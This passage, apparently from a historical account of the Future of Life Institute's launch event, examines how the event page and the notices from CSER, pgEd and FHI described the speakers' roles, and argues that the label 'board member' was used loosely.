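Aguirre told the people in the auditorium about the board, but anyone who only read about the event would have had more trouble working out who belonged to FLI.

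The event page didn't identify anyone on stage as an adviser or Tallinn as a founder, although it said he supported "numerous research organizations" working on existential risk. The advisers' biographies covered their careers but not their role at FLI, and the booklet for the Puerto Rico conference did the same seven months later. A reader could easily have taken all six for independent experts, although four of them had a formal tie to the host.

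CSER introduced Tallinn as one of FLI's five "founding members" but didn't connect the three advisers with FLI. The notice from pgEd didn't mention a board, and it said that Wu "has been invited" to speak, which supports the view that she was a guest.

Unlike CSER and pgEd, the Future of Humanity Institute said that some of the speakers were on FLI's board. But its notice, published four days before the event, called both Tallinn and the three advisers (Alda, Church and Wilczek) "board members". It named none of the other four founders, so readers could have concluded that the advisers ran FLI with Tallinn.

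FHI may have picked up this wording from FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015), a short report on a debate at a technology policy think tank, called Russell an "FLI board member" although he was an adviser, not a director. FLI published the report more than a year after the launch, so it can't show where FHI got the phrase, but it shows that FLI also used "board member" loosely. The phrase alone is therefore no evidence that someone helped govern the institute.
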